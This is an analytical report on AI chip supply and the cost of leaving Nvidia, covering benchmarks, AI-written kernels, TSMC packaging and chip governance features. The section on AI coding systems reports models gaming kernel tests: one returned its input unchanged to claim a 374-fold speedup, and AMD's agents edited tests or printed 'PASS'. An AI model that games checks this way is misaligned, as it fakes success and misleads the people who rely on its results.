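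Debugging tools get less attention than kernels but can take up just as much of an engineer's time. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written kernels on Nvidia's chips and five other platforms, including China's Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX. One of its checks uses a profiler, a tool that records what the chip actually ran. That check could be used only on Nvidia's hardware because the other platforms had no equivalent profiler.

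AI researchers' experience is also concentrated on Nvidia chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts mentions of chips in AI papers and projects about 49,300 for 2026, based on papers published up to June. Nvidia accounts for 91% of these mentions and AMD for 1%, although AMD's count nearly doubled in a year. Mentions of TPUs fell by 7%, even though Google trains its main models on them.

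These counts are a better guide to the chips students and academics learn on than to the chips companies use. According to its notes, the State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026) covers papers that cite specific chips, so it misses unpublished work. Published models are not much more informative. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* (2026) audited the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform and found that few developers disclose their training hardware.

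### How fast the alternatives are

The best-known independent comparison of AMD and Nvidia for training dates from December 2024, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis spent five months testing AMD's MI300X against Nvidia's H100 and H200. In one test, they timed matrix multiplications of the sizes Meta had used to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and took the median of many runs.

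| 16-bit matrix multiplication | Rated speed (trillion FLOP per second) | Measured speed | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 989 | About 720 | 73% |
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | About 620 | 47% |

The AMD chip was 14% slower than Nvidia's, although its specifications implied it would be a third faster. In 8-bit arithmetic it was 22% slower. These were AMD's better results, from a special version of the software that one of its principal engineers had assembled by hand. With the public version, the chip was slower still, and most of the tests needed workarounds. One bug made the command that most PyTorch users rely on for matrix multiplication much slower than another that should have done the same thing, because AMD had connected the two commands to different libraries.

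SemiAnalysis has since become far more positive about AMD. When it first wrote about AMD's software, it gave the company no chance of catching up with Nvidia. By July 2026, Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, thought AMD had a "great chance of success" if it could fix production problems with its new Helios racks and give its software teams enough GPUs for testing. Most of their evidence concerns inference, though, and recent independent tests of large training runs on AMD's chips are hard to find.

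MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, partly fills that gap by measuring how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. The results are audited, but companies run the tests themselves and choose which ones to enter. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell Tops Every MLPerf 6.0 Training Benchmark* reports that only Nvidia's platform had results in all seven tests of the June 2026 round, and that several of the largest tests had no competing entry. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) reports that AMD entered three tests. The times below come from Nvidia (2026).

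| Test | GPUs in Nvidia's fastest run | Minutes | Did AMD enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 8,192 | 2.02 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192 | 7.07 | No |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 512 | 7.43 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 4.46 | Yes |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuning | 512 | 0.40 | Yes |
| FLUX.1 (images) | 512 | 17.1 | Yes |
| DLRM (recommendations) | 64 | 0.67 | No |

AMD did well in the tests it entered. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, relays a vendor's claim that AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's B200 were within 5–6% of each other on the main language-model tests. AMD says its time for fine-tuning Llama 2 improved 3.5-fold in just over a year, but part of that gain came from switching from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic. AMD also says that FLUX.1 was its first MLPerf training entry to use more than one server, so its language-model results presumably came from single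 servers. Those results show that AMD's chip is competitive in a small group, but they don't show how well thousands of the chips work together.

The hardware was part of that problem. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) judged that the MI355X could not compete with Nvidia's rack-sized GB200 system for training frontier models. AMD's fastest links joined only eight MI355X chips, whereas Nvidia's joined 72. AMD's new Helios racks also join 72, so that difference should disappear as AMD delivers them.

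Google and Amazon have published less data that outsiders can compare. In a 2025 MLPerf round, Google entered its TPU in only one test, image generation, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*. Google has trained frontier models on TPUs, which is better evidence for the chips, but this doesn't show how much slower an outside developer would be in its first year of using them.

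Inference tests show how much results depend on software. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, August 2026) introduced a benchmark for the long, many-step sessions typical of AI agents. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* reports that on one model, Nvidia's chips were up to five times cheaper per token than AMD's when both ran the same open-source serving software. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* found that on another model, AMD's MI355X running AMD's own software beat Nvidia's newer GB300 racks under some conditions. It also found that Nvidia's older Hopper chips did poorly on that model because nobody had written tuned kernels for it. Even on Nvidia's hardware, good performance depends on someone writing tuned kernels for each new model.

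### What it costs to use several vendors

Keeping software working on several kinds of chip takes continuing work. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in detail three bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025, when the company was serving Claude on Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and TPUs. Two of the bugs affected TPUs.

The bug in XLA was the harder of the two to find. To choose the next token, Claude calculates a probability for every candidate, with the work spread over many chips. The model did this in 16-bit arithmetic, but XLA converted some steps to 32-bit to make them faster. Different steps could then rank different tokens as most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic noticed the problem in December 2024 and added a workaround.

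In late August 2025, Anthropic's engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. On TPUs, the error could come and go depending on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's usual evaluations did not detect it. The company withdrew the change from one model on 4 September and from another on 12 September, and worked with Google's compiler team on a fix.

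This is only partly evidence that using several vendors is difficult. The bug that affected the most requests, 16% of those to one model in the worst hour, sent them to the wrong servers and was unrelated to the type of chip. Nvidia's software has bugs too. But Anthropic says every infrastructure change needs careful validation on all its platforms, and each platform it adds increases that work. A developer with four vendors and two generations of chips from each would have eight versions to test.

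The account also concerns serving a finished model rather than training one. A similar fault during training could do more harm, because slightly wrong arithmetic might produce a worse model without stopping the run, and engineers could take weeks to find the cause.

AMD's software has had comparable faults. Shan and colleagues found that before March 2026, the DeepSeek-R1 model scored almost zero on a maths test when it was spread over several AMD servers in one way, but above 95% with a simpler set-up. AMD has fixed that fault, but in July there was still a smaller drop in accuracy at one specific number of simultaneous requests.

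Some of the work also has to be redone for each generation of chips. Nvidia's new Rubin chips use instructions very similar to Blackwell's, so many kernels need only modest changes. But AMD's MI455X has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X. Shan and colleagues reported in July 2026 that PyTorch had only just added basic support for the MI455X, that no released version could use the chip yet, and that many of the most valuable kernels did not exist. A developer that learned to use the MI355X in 2025 therefore still had a lot to do before it could train on the Helios racks it had ordered.

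### Can AI systems write the missing code?

AI coding systems are making the first stage of a move much easier. According to Shan and colleagues, Anthropic's head of compute, Tom Brown, used Claude to get the company's internal inference software running on AMD hardware over a weekend. SemiAnalysis used coding agents to help get new models running on AMD's chips soon after release, and said two or three engineers could not have done this a few months earlier. The Next Web's *Nvidia's real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* calls coding agents and the shift towards inference the first credible threats to CUDA's dominance.

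Writing a kernel that works is much easier than writing one that is fast. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, asked seven leading models to replace standard PyTorch code with custom CUDA kernels for 250 problems. The best model, GPT-5.5, produced a correct kernel for at least 96% of the problems at every level of difficulty. Its kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch under the benchmark's original rules, but only 0.88 times as fast, and so slower than PyTorch, under stricter rules.

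Two measurement errors explain the difference. The original benchmark ran PyTorch without a common setting that speeds up matrix multiplication on modern Nvidia chips, so the AI-written code was compared with an artificially slow baseline. Its test data was also too narrow. For example, one step in many models replaces negative numbers with zero, but the test inputs contained no negative numbers, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged and scored a 374-fold speedup. To catch such tricks, Zhang and colleagues added tests with the same inputs made negative, tripled or divided by 100.

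Each model had five separate attempts at a problem and could not see its errors. Agents that can run their code and try again do better. On 210 operations in the study by Zang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote working code for 41% in a single attempt and 87% as an agent. But the agent's working kernels ran on average at 0.78 times the speed of the existing ones.

AI agents are less reliable at writing kernels for unfamiliar hardware. AutoKernel, an agent that specialises in this task, succeeded on 87% of 110 operations on an Nvidia chip but on 25% of the same operations on Iluvatar CoreX. This is probably because models have seen much more code for Nvidia's chips.

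Documentation can make up for some of that. Tschand and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write TPU kernels in Pallas, a language much rarer than CUDA in models' training data. At first, only 5.8% of its attempts were correct. Adding a selection of TPU documentation and examples to the prompt raised that to 37.3%, and with up to 144 attempts at each problem, the model solved 48 of 50. The average speedup over XLA was 1.28, but counting failed or slow kernels as equal to XLA raised that average. On the eight problems that also had expert kernels, the best AI method averaged 1.60 times XLA's speed, while the expert kernels averaged 2.08 times.

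Specialised agents can write kernels cheaply. Zang and colleagues describe them as costly because they used about 5 million tokens for each working kernel, but that comes to about $7 at the study's average price (about $20,000 for just over 15 billion tokens). Paying an engineer to write the kernel would cost far more, even if someone still had to check and tune the agent's version.

None of the studies measures what it would take to move a frontier training run. KernelBench's largest problems represent inference, whereas training also needs kernels that calculate how to adjust the model. *KernelGenBench* did not name TPUs, Trainium or AMD's Instinct among its platforms. Most benchmarks also weight every kernel equally. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) tries to correct this by taking operations from real services and giving more weight to those that use more chip time.

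Agents also need tests they can't cheat on, and chips to run those tests. AMD's engineers had to stop their kernel-writing agents from editing the tests or just printing "PASS". Shan and colleagues report that AMD's software teams have less than a tenth of the long-term GPU capacity that Nvidia's have, and that coding agents have made the shortage worse. A large AI developer with its own fleet of AMD chips may therefore be better able to use these agents than AMD is.

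### What Nvidia's margin reveals

If leaving Nvidia is difficult, buyers should be willing to pay extra to stay. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was about 75% in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 sells for $43,000, so at that margin it would cost about $10,750 to make. At the 60% margin that Epoch AI assumes Broadcom earns on TPUs, the B300 would sell for about $27,000. The difference of roughly $16,000 per chip is a crude estimate of how much extra buyers pay to stay with Nvidia.

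Lock-in explains only part of that premium. Nvidia's margin was about 65% three years earlier, when CUDA was already 15 years old and most AI researchers used it. Demand then grew. When chips are scarce, a seller can raise its prices even if customers could switch for free, because the alternatives are sold out too. Gaming chips also made up a smaller share of Nvidia's sales by 2025, which makes the two margins hard to compare.

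Better hardware adds to the margin as well. A buyer will pay more for a system that trains a model sooner or uses less electricity, whatever software it runs. Gross margin also leaves out research and development, so some of it pays for designing the chips and developing CUDA itself. The margin will be a better test of lock-in when chips are no longer scarce. If Nvidia could keep it near 75% while rivals had comparable chips to spare, switching costs would be the most likely reason.

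AMD's discounts also suggest that switching is hard, but they are just as hard to interpret. Shan and colleagues calculate that the share warrants AMD gave OpenAI and Meta could be worth about 105% of what the two companies pay for its chips, if AMD's share price reaches $600 and both customers buy the full amount. AMD may be compensating them for the software work and the risk of switching. It may also be paying for famous customers who will attract others, as new competitors often do in markets with little lock-in.

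### Who can afford to move

Whether a move saves money depends mostly on how many chips the developer buys. Public figures for the cost of a full move are hard to find, but suppose it takes 50 engineers one year, at $1 million each including overheads. If the developer saves $16,000 per chip, it recovers the $50 million after buying about 3,100 chips. If the new chips are 20% less efficient, it needs 25% more of them, so the saving falls to about $9,400 for each Nvidia chip replaced and the break-even point rises to about 5,300 Nvidia chips replaced.

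An academic group is usually far below that number. A group with 32 GPUs would save at most about $500,000 by switching, enough to pay one engineer for six months. Its students build on code that other researchers published for Nvidia's chips, and a few weeks of debugging can make them miss a conference deadline. Academics do train on other hardware when someone else has prepared it. On the LUMI supercomputer, for example, the operators and AMD could support many groups at once.

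A mid-sized company's switching costs depend on how unusual its models are. If it fine-tunes a popular open model, it can probably move to AMD with a few engineers and few changes to its PyTorch code, or rent TPUs if it already uses JAX. If it has written its own CUDA kernels, the financial case for switching is weaker. With 500 GPUs, at the lower saving of $9,400 each, it would save about $4.7 million, roughly the cost of five engineers for a year. Many such companies rent their chips, so they would save only what the cloud provider passed on. AI coding systems probably help this group most, because they reduce the number of specialists it would have to hire.

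Cost is a minor obstacle for a frontier laboratory. On 100,000 chips, even the lower saving is about $940 million, nearly 20 times the assumed cost of the move. Google has no need to move, and Anthropic has spent years making its software work across vendors. OpenAI and Meta have more work left to do. Shan and colleagues also report that most of Meta's MI455 orders are for a version with half the processing power and memory, meant for recommending content, and that Meta's frontier-model team has no interest in it.

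A lab can hire engineers more easily than it can shorten the time a move takes. DeepSeek's reported failure to train a model on Huawei's chips suggests even a strong engineering team can get stuck. A lab that had trained only on Nvidia chips would probably need several months before it could trust a new platform with its largest run, and longer if the chips were as new as AMD's MI455X. It could do most of that work in advance on a small number of the new chips, while its main models kept training on Nvidia's.

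## Could other chip makers supply enough to replace Nvidia?

A frontier laboratory can afford to move its training off Nvidia, but it can do so only if another vendor has chips to sell. Other vendors could not replace Nvidia for the whole market before about 2028, because they depend on the same few factories as Nvidia, which has reserved much of the output. But they already make enough accelerators for the largest training runs of one or two developers.

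### The suppliers that vendors share

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design their chips but outsource manufacturing, mostly to TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer. Google's orders reach TSMC mainly through Broadcom. In 2026, nearly all the leading AI accelerators were moving to the same TSMC process, N3. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, which summarises research by SemiAnalysis, lists Nvidia's Rubin, Google's latest TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X.

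Each accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of memory dies stacked so that data can move in and out quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. HBM takes up roughly three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory, according to SemiAnalysis, and the newest generation could take nearly four times as much. Memory makers therefore have to give up a lot of ordinary memory to make more HBM.

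The dies and the memory then go into a single package. TSMC's method, CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), places them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring, and mounts the interposer on a substrate that connects it to the circuit board. A Blackwell GPU has two large dies and eight HBM stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. The article also says that a Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as the older Hopper, and that a Rubin could take up to seven times as long.

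A shortage at any of these steps limits the number of finished accelerators. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026 (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). SemiAnalysis expected TSMC's N3 lines to run above their normal capacity in the second half of the year. Memory was also in short supply.

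### Why new capacity takes years

To expand, a manufacturer needs a clean, vibration-free building, specialised machines and trained staff. Packaging machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive after they are ordered, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). Engineers then have to install each machine and bring its defect rate down.

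TSMC was also late to expand. SemiAnalysis notes that the AI building boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. Demand then exceeded the company's new plans, and by July 2026 TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated, according to one of its executives. SemiAnalysis thinks TSMC will need at least two more years to fully meet demand.

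The next table gives estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in wafers per month, none of which TSMC itself disclosed. The estimates from the investment bank Morgan Stanley appear in 莊's *AI需求未降溫！大摩揭供應鏈真相* and 聯合新聞網's *大摩：2028年AI半導體支出增幅將高於CSP資本支出增幅 看好二台廠*. The others are industry estimates relayed by Tom's Hardware and a forecast by Taiwanese investment advisers in 聯合新聞網's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估*.

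| Estimate | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, July 2026 | 120,000 | 200,000 | — |
| Morgan Stanley, September 2026 | 130,000 | 200,000 | 260,000 |
| Industry estimates, late 2026 | Over 106,000 | 227,000 | — |
| Taiwanese advisers, June 2026 | — | 180,000 | 220,000 |

The estimates for 2026 differ by about 20%, partly because some are for the end of the year and others may be averages. All show rapid growth. Morgan Stanley's estimate for the end of 2025 is 70,000 wafers a month, so capacity would nearly quadruple in three years.

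### Who gets the packaging

Nvidia probably accounts for just under half of CoWoS demand in 2026. According to 快科技's *台积电订单排名出炉* (2026), Morgan Stanley expects total demand of 1.39 million wafers in 2026 and 2.69 million in 2027. It expects Nvidia's GPUs to take 910,000 wafers in 2027, 40% more than the year before, which implies about 650,000 in 2026, or 47% of the total. (The article counts Nvidia's allocation in chips, but it must mean wafers, because Nvidia sells several million GPUs a year.)

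Public estimates of the other customers' shares in 2026 are hard to find, but those for 2027 allow a rough division of demand. 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports estimates from DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, for Broadcom and MediaTek, the two companies that help Google produce TPUs. AMD's allocation comes from a Morgan Stanley estimate in 聯合新聞網's *外資驚爆輝達、超微2027戰略地圖定錨！ 這些台廠躍升大贏家*.

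| Customer and product | Wafers in 2027 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | 910,000 | 34% |
| Broadcom and MediaTek, largely TPUs | 393,000 | 15% |
| AMD at TSMC, GPUs and server processors | 240,000 | 9% |
| AMD and Nvidia server processors, packaged elsewhere | 466,000 | 17% |
| Everything else, including Amazon | 685,000 | 25% |

The shares in this table are approximate because the table combines two sets of estimates. The totals are similar, at 2.64 million wafers from DIGITIMES (2.17 million at TSMC and 0.47 million at other packaging companies) and 2.69 million from Morgan Stanley. But DIGITIMES expects Nvidia to add about 400,000 wafers in 2027, while Morgan Stanley's figures imply 260,000. With the larger increase, Nvidia's share would be about 39%.

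Rival accelerators are not necessarily gaining all the packaging capacity that Nvidia loses. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) attributes much of the expected shift to demand for the CPUs that run AI agents' ordinary software. AMD's new server CPU, Venice, uses the same type of packaging as its GPUs. In September, Morgan Stanley warned that Venice would limit production of AI GPUs because outside packaging companies were expanding slowly. It cut its forecast for AMD's 2027 production of MI450 and MI455 GPUs to between 1.0 and 1.3 million, from 1.5 million in July.

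### What Nvidia has reserved

Nvidia discloses the total value of its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity. The figures below are those disclosures, as reported in Realtid's *Nvidias dolda miljardrisk* and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

| End of | Commitments |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | $4.9 billion |
| January 2024 | $16.1 billion |
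| January 2025 | $30.8 billion |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion |
| April 2026 | $119 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion |

Realtid cautions that the July 2026 figure was unaudited and uses a somewhat broader definition than the annual figures. Even so, the commitments more than tripled in six months, which Nvidia attributes mainly to memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* reports that the increase of $160 billion between April and July included a supply agreement with SK Hynix.

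More than half of the $390 billion is for Nvidia's 2028 financial year, which runs from early 2027 to January 2028. Nvidia had committed $203 billion for that year by October, up from the $87 billion that TrendForce reported in August. The rest is $69 billion for the remainder of the current financial year, $92 billion for the year to January 2029 and $26 billion for later years.

Public figures for the physical amount of HBM produced in 2026, or for each maker's share, are hard to find. Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to ship 5.4 million Blackwells that year, which would need about 43 million HBM stacks at eight per Blackwell. For 2027, the bank forecasts that all AI chips will use up to 50.6 billion gigabits of HBM, or 6.3 billion gigabytes, with Nvidia as the largest buyer. DIGITIMES expects 26 million high-end accelerators in the same year, so each would have about 240 gigabytes. That is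 plausible for such chips, which suggests that the two forecasts are consistent.

Some of Nvidia's spending reserves existing capacity, and some pays for capacity that might not otherwise be built. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that it was providing billions of dollars for new packaging lines at SPIL, a Taiwanese company. The lines will increase the capacity dedicated to Nvidia by mid-2029. Kinsus, which makes substrates, plans to increase its capacity for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. These deals do not reduce the capacity available to rivals today, but rivals will not be able to use the added capacity.

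### Does scarcity prevent substitution?

In the short run, scarcity prevents most buyers from leaving Nvidia. Nvidia supplies about 65% of new AI computing power, so if it stopped selling chips but kept its manufacturing capacity, its rivals would have to nearly triple their output to fill the gap. TSMC's customers other than Nvidia have about 69,000 of its 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month. If they received all the capacity TSMC adds through 2028, they would have 199,000 a month, or 2.9 times as many. If they used the extra wafers for accelerators, they could roughly match the market's 2026 supply in 2028, but Nvidia has already booked much of the new capacity.

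Nvidia can't get enough capacity either. In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia said that its customers' forecasts pointed to demand doubling in the next financial year, but that it could increase supply by only about 70%. It has since raised its supply growth forecast to 75%. It expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028.

Because of this excess demand, a developer that left Nvidia would not necessarily free any packaging or memory for rivals, since waiting customers would buy the chips it gave up. Rivals would get capacity from Nvidia only if Nvidia lost so many customers that no one was left waiting and its total orders fell.

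If that happened, much of the capacity could move. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC adjusted its allocations in the third quarter of 2026 as major customers changed their orders, and gave more N3 capacity to Annapurna, Amazon's chip-design unit. TSMC has also been giving AI chips some of the N3 wafers freed by weaker phone sales. SemiAnalysis calculates that moving a quarter of the phone makers' N3 wafers would allow TSMC to make about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more of Google's seventh-generation TPUs.

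The packaging lines are probably largely interchangeable as well. Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips use a version of CoWoS called CoWoS-L. DIGITIMES expects 54.6% of high-end accelerators, or about 14 million chips, to use CoWoS-L in 2027. That is twice the 7 million Rubins that Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to ship, so rivals must account for many of the rest.

Nvidia's contracts would slow the transfer. Nvidia would still owe its suppliers for capacity it no longer needed, so it would have a strong reason to cut prices and keep using that capacity before giving it up. It faced a smaller version of this problem in the quarter to April 2025, when the United States stopped sales of the H20 to China and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. Its commitments were then just under $30 billion, less than a tenth of what they are now.

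### How long a transfer would take

Recent orders and expansions give a rough idea of the delays. Some of the dates in the table are plans and could slip.

| Step | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Order to first racks, for a chip still in development | OpenAI and AMD, October 2025 to November 2026 | 13 months |
| Order to first gigawatt, for a chip entering production | Anthropic and AMD, July 2026 to first half of 2027 | 6–12 months |
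| Delivery of packaging machines | TSMC's suppliers, 2026 | 7–9 months |
| New supplier of interposers | GlobalFoundries, late 2026 to first half of 2028 | 14–20 months |
| New substrate lines | Kinsus, November 2026 to third quarter of 2028 | 20–22 months |
| New packaging lines | SPIL, November 2026 to mid-2029 | About 2.5 years |

If a rival already had a finished design and TSMC gave it some of Nvidia's wafers, the extra chips would probably be ready in 6 to 12 months, because the rival would not have to wait for new machines or buildings. Data centres would then need time to install the chips. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave took about three months to do this in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year.

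A rival without a finished chip would take much longer, because it would have to design one, test the first samples and fix any faults. It would also have to qualify the memory, which means proving that a particular maker's HBM works reliably with its processor. The memory Nvidia gave up might need this step before a rival could use it, but public timings for HBM qualification are hard to find.

### Moving a tenth of Nvidia's packaging

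Suppose that TSMC moved a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 packaging allocation, or 65,000 wafers a year, to a rival. Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to ship 5.4 million Blackwells and 2 million Rubins in 2026. Dividing those 7.4 million GPUs by 650,000 wafers gives an average of 11.4 per wafer. If the rival's packages were about the same size, it could make

65,000 × 11.4 ≈ 740,000 accelerators a year.

The rival would also need enough N3 wafers and about 6 million HBM stacks, so a tenth of Nvidia's memory would have to go to the rival as well. If each accelerator matched Google's Ironwood TPU, the year's production would provide 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about as much computing power as OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025.

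A 100-day training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 31,000 Ironwood chips, and one of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 310,000. Both numbers quadruple under the cautious assumptions of 16-bit arithmetic and 20% utilisation. The table also covers the case where the rival's packages are larger and only eight fit on a wafer.

| Packages per wafer | Training efficiency | Accelerators a year | Simultaneous runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Simultaneous runs of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
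|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4 | Standard | 740,000 | 24 | 2.4 |
| 11.4 | Cautious | 740,000 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 8 | Standard | 520,000 | 17 | 1.7 |
| 8 | Cautious | 520,000 | 4 | 0.4 |

Even in the bottom row, one developer with all the chips could complete the larger run in about 240 days. The example assumes that the chips are used only for training, whereas a real developer would use many of them to serve customers. It also counts only one year's production, though the chips would remain useful for several years.

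### Suppliers outside the bottleneck

Intel's EMIB is the most developed alternative to CoWoS. It puts small silicon bridges into the substrate instead of using a full interposer. Figures for its output in 2026 are hard to find. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* cites analysts who expect one version, EMIB-T, to have capacity equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. The 2027 figure is no more than a tenth of TSMC's projected capacity, but at 11.4 packages per wafer it would be enough for 2.1 to 2.7 million accelerators a year.

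DIGITIMES expects Amazon to use another version of EMIB for some Trainium3 chips in the first half of 2027, and Google to use EMIB-T for its ninth-generation TPU a year later. This would ease the packaging shortage, but the chips would still need scarce HBM and advanced dies, and the dies would probably still come mostly from TSMC.

Specialist packaging companies are also expanding, including Taiwan's ASE, which owns SPIL, and Amkor of the United States. DIGITIMES' figures imply that the two handled only about 85,000 CoWoS-type wafers in 2026. They will handle more than five times as many in 2027, but most of the growth is in AMD's and Nvidia's server processors. Nvidia has signed agreements worth nearly $3 billion to support Amkor's expansion.

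China is building a separate supply chain that does not depend on TSMC's allocations. Huawei sold roughly 800,000 accelerators in 2025, and reliable figures for 2026 are hard to find. Chinese companies make up for weaker processors by putting more dies in each package and connecting more chips in each cluster, according to Morgan Stanley. This production is unlikely to help American developers, who can buy better chips elsewhere.

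### The whole market and a single developer

The shortage is much less of an obstacle for one developer than for the whole market. A training run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need 310,000 Ironwood-class chips, which would take about 27,000 wafers at 11.4 packages per wafer. That is 2% of the CoWoS demand Morgan Stanley expects in 2026 and 1% of what it expects in 2027. On the cautious assumptions, the run would take 8% of the 2026 demand and 4% of the 2027 demand.

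Other chip makers could supply these chips without taking capacity from Nvidia. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, enough for two runs of this size at standard efficiency. The 1.0 to 1.3 million GPUs that AMD may make in 2027 could support at least three such runs, since its new chips are faster than Ironwood TPUs. Many of these chips already have buyers, but those buyers include frontier developers such as Anthropic, which has contracts with several vendors.

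A developer without such contracts might have to outbid other customers, which it could probably afford. TSMC is reportedly considering premiums that could raise some costs by up to 25% for customers who want more than their original allocation. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 Blackwell GPU costs about $6,400 to make. If a rival's chip cost the same and its whole cost rose by 25%, the increase would be $1,600 per chip, or about $500 million for 310,000 chips. Memory has become more expensive since that estimate, but the increase would still be small for a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on computing power.

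The shortage of rival chips protects Nvidia's market position better than it would protect a cap on frontier training. Thousands of ordinary customers could dislike a governance feature and still have to buy Nvidia's chips because other chip makers couldn't supply enough. But one or two of the best-funded developers could train their largest models on the rival chips available.

This difference may shrink as frontier developers take a larger share of the world's computing power. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total, and their computing power grows a third faster each year than the world's. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If either company stopped buying Nvidia chips at that point, Nvidia's rivals would need a large part of the world's packaging and memory to supply it.

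Training runs are also growing faster than packaging capacity. If the four- to fivefold annual growth reported by Epoch AI continues, the largest runs would reach about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028. With Ironwood-class chips, such a run would need about 270,000 wafers, or nearly 9% of TSMC's projected CoWoS capacity for the year. Newer chips will provide more computing power per wafer, so the real share should be lower, but a developer would still find it harder than today to get enough non-Nvidia chips at short notice.

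## Would governance features drive buyers to other vendors?

Checks on a chip's location would probably not drive many buyers away from Nvidia, because they would burden a buyer far less than changing vendors would. A revocable licence might drive many away, especially buyers who distrust the issuer or already run their models on other chips. Real cases are hard to interpret because export rules and chip shortages affected sales at the same time.

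### The buyer's decision

A buyer should leave Nvidia if

*F* > *S* + *L*.

*F* is the expected cost of the governance feature over the life of the chips, the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. *S* is the cost of adapting software and retraining engineers. *L* is what the buyer loses on price, performance or delivery time by taking another vendor's chips. If those chips are cheaper for the same work, *L* can be negative, and the buyer may have a reason to switch even without the feature.

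Take a $10 billion order, enough for about 230,000 of Nvidia's B300s at Epoch AI's estimated price. All the inputs below are assumptions.

| Cost of leaving Nvidia | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Software and engineers | 50 engineers for a year at $1 million each | $50 million |
| Price and performance | Rival hardware costs 5% more for the same work | $500 million |
| Delivery | Chips with a five-year life arrive six months late | $1 billion |
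| Total | | $1.55 billion |

The delivery cost values each month of use at one-sixtieth of the order. A developer racing its competitors would probably put it higher.

Suppose first that Nvidia's chips come with a location audit. Staff time for the audit costs $5 million over five years, and there is a 10% chance of a false alarm that stops all the chips for a week. A week's use is worth about $38 million, so the risk of a false alarm adds $3.8 million to the expected cost. The total is about $9 million, less than 1% of the cost of leaving, so the buyer should stay even if this estimate is a hundred times too low.

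Now suppose the chips need a licence that the issuer could withdraw. If the issuer withdrew it halfway through the chips' lives, the buyer would lose half their value, or $5 billion. The buyer's decision then depends on how likely it thinks withdrawal is.

| Feature | Assumed chance of withdrawal | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location audit | None | $9 million | Stay |
| Licence, buyer trusts the issuer | 2% | $100 million | Stay |
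| Licence, buyer has some doubts | 10% | $500 million | Stay |
| Licence, buyer expects sanctions | 50% | $2.5 billion | Leave |

The break-even point is a 31% chance of withdrawal ($1.55 billion divided by $5 billion). Many buyers would switch vendors at a lower chance, since losing every chip at once could bankrupt a small cloud company. Others might split the order between two vendors as insurance.

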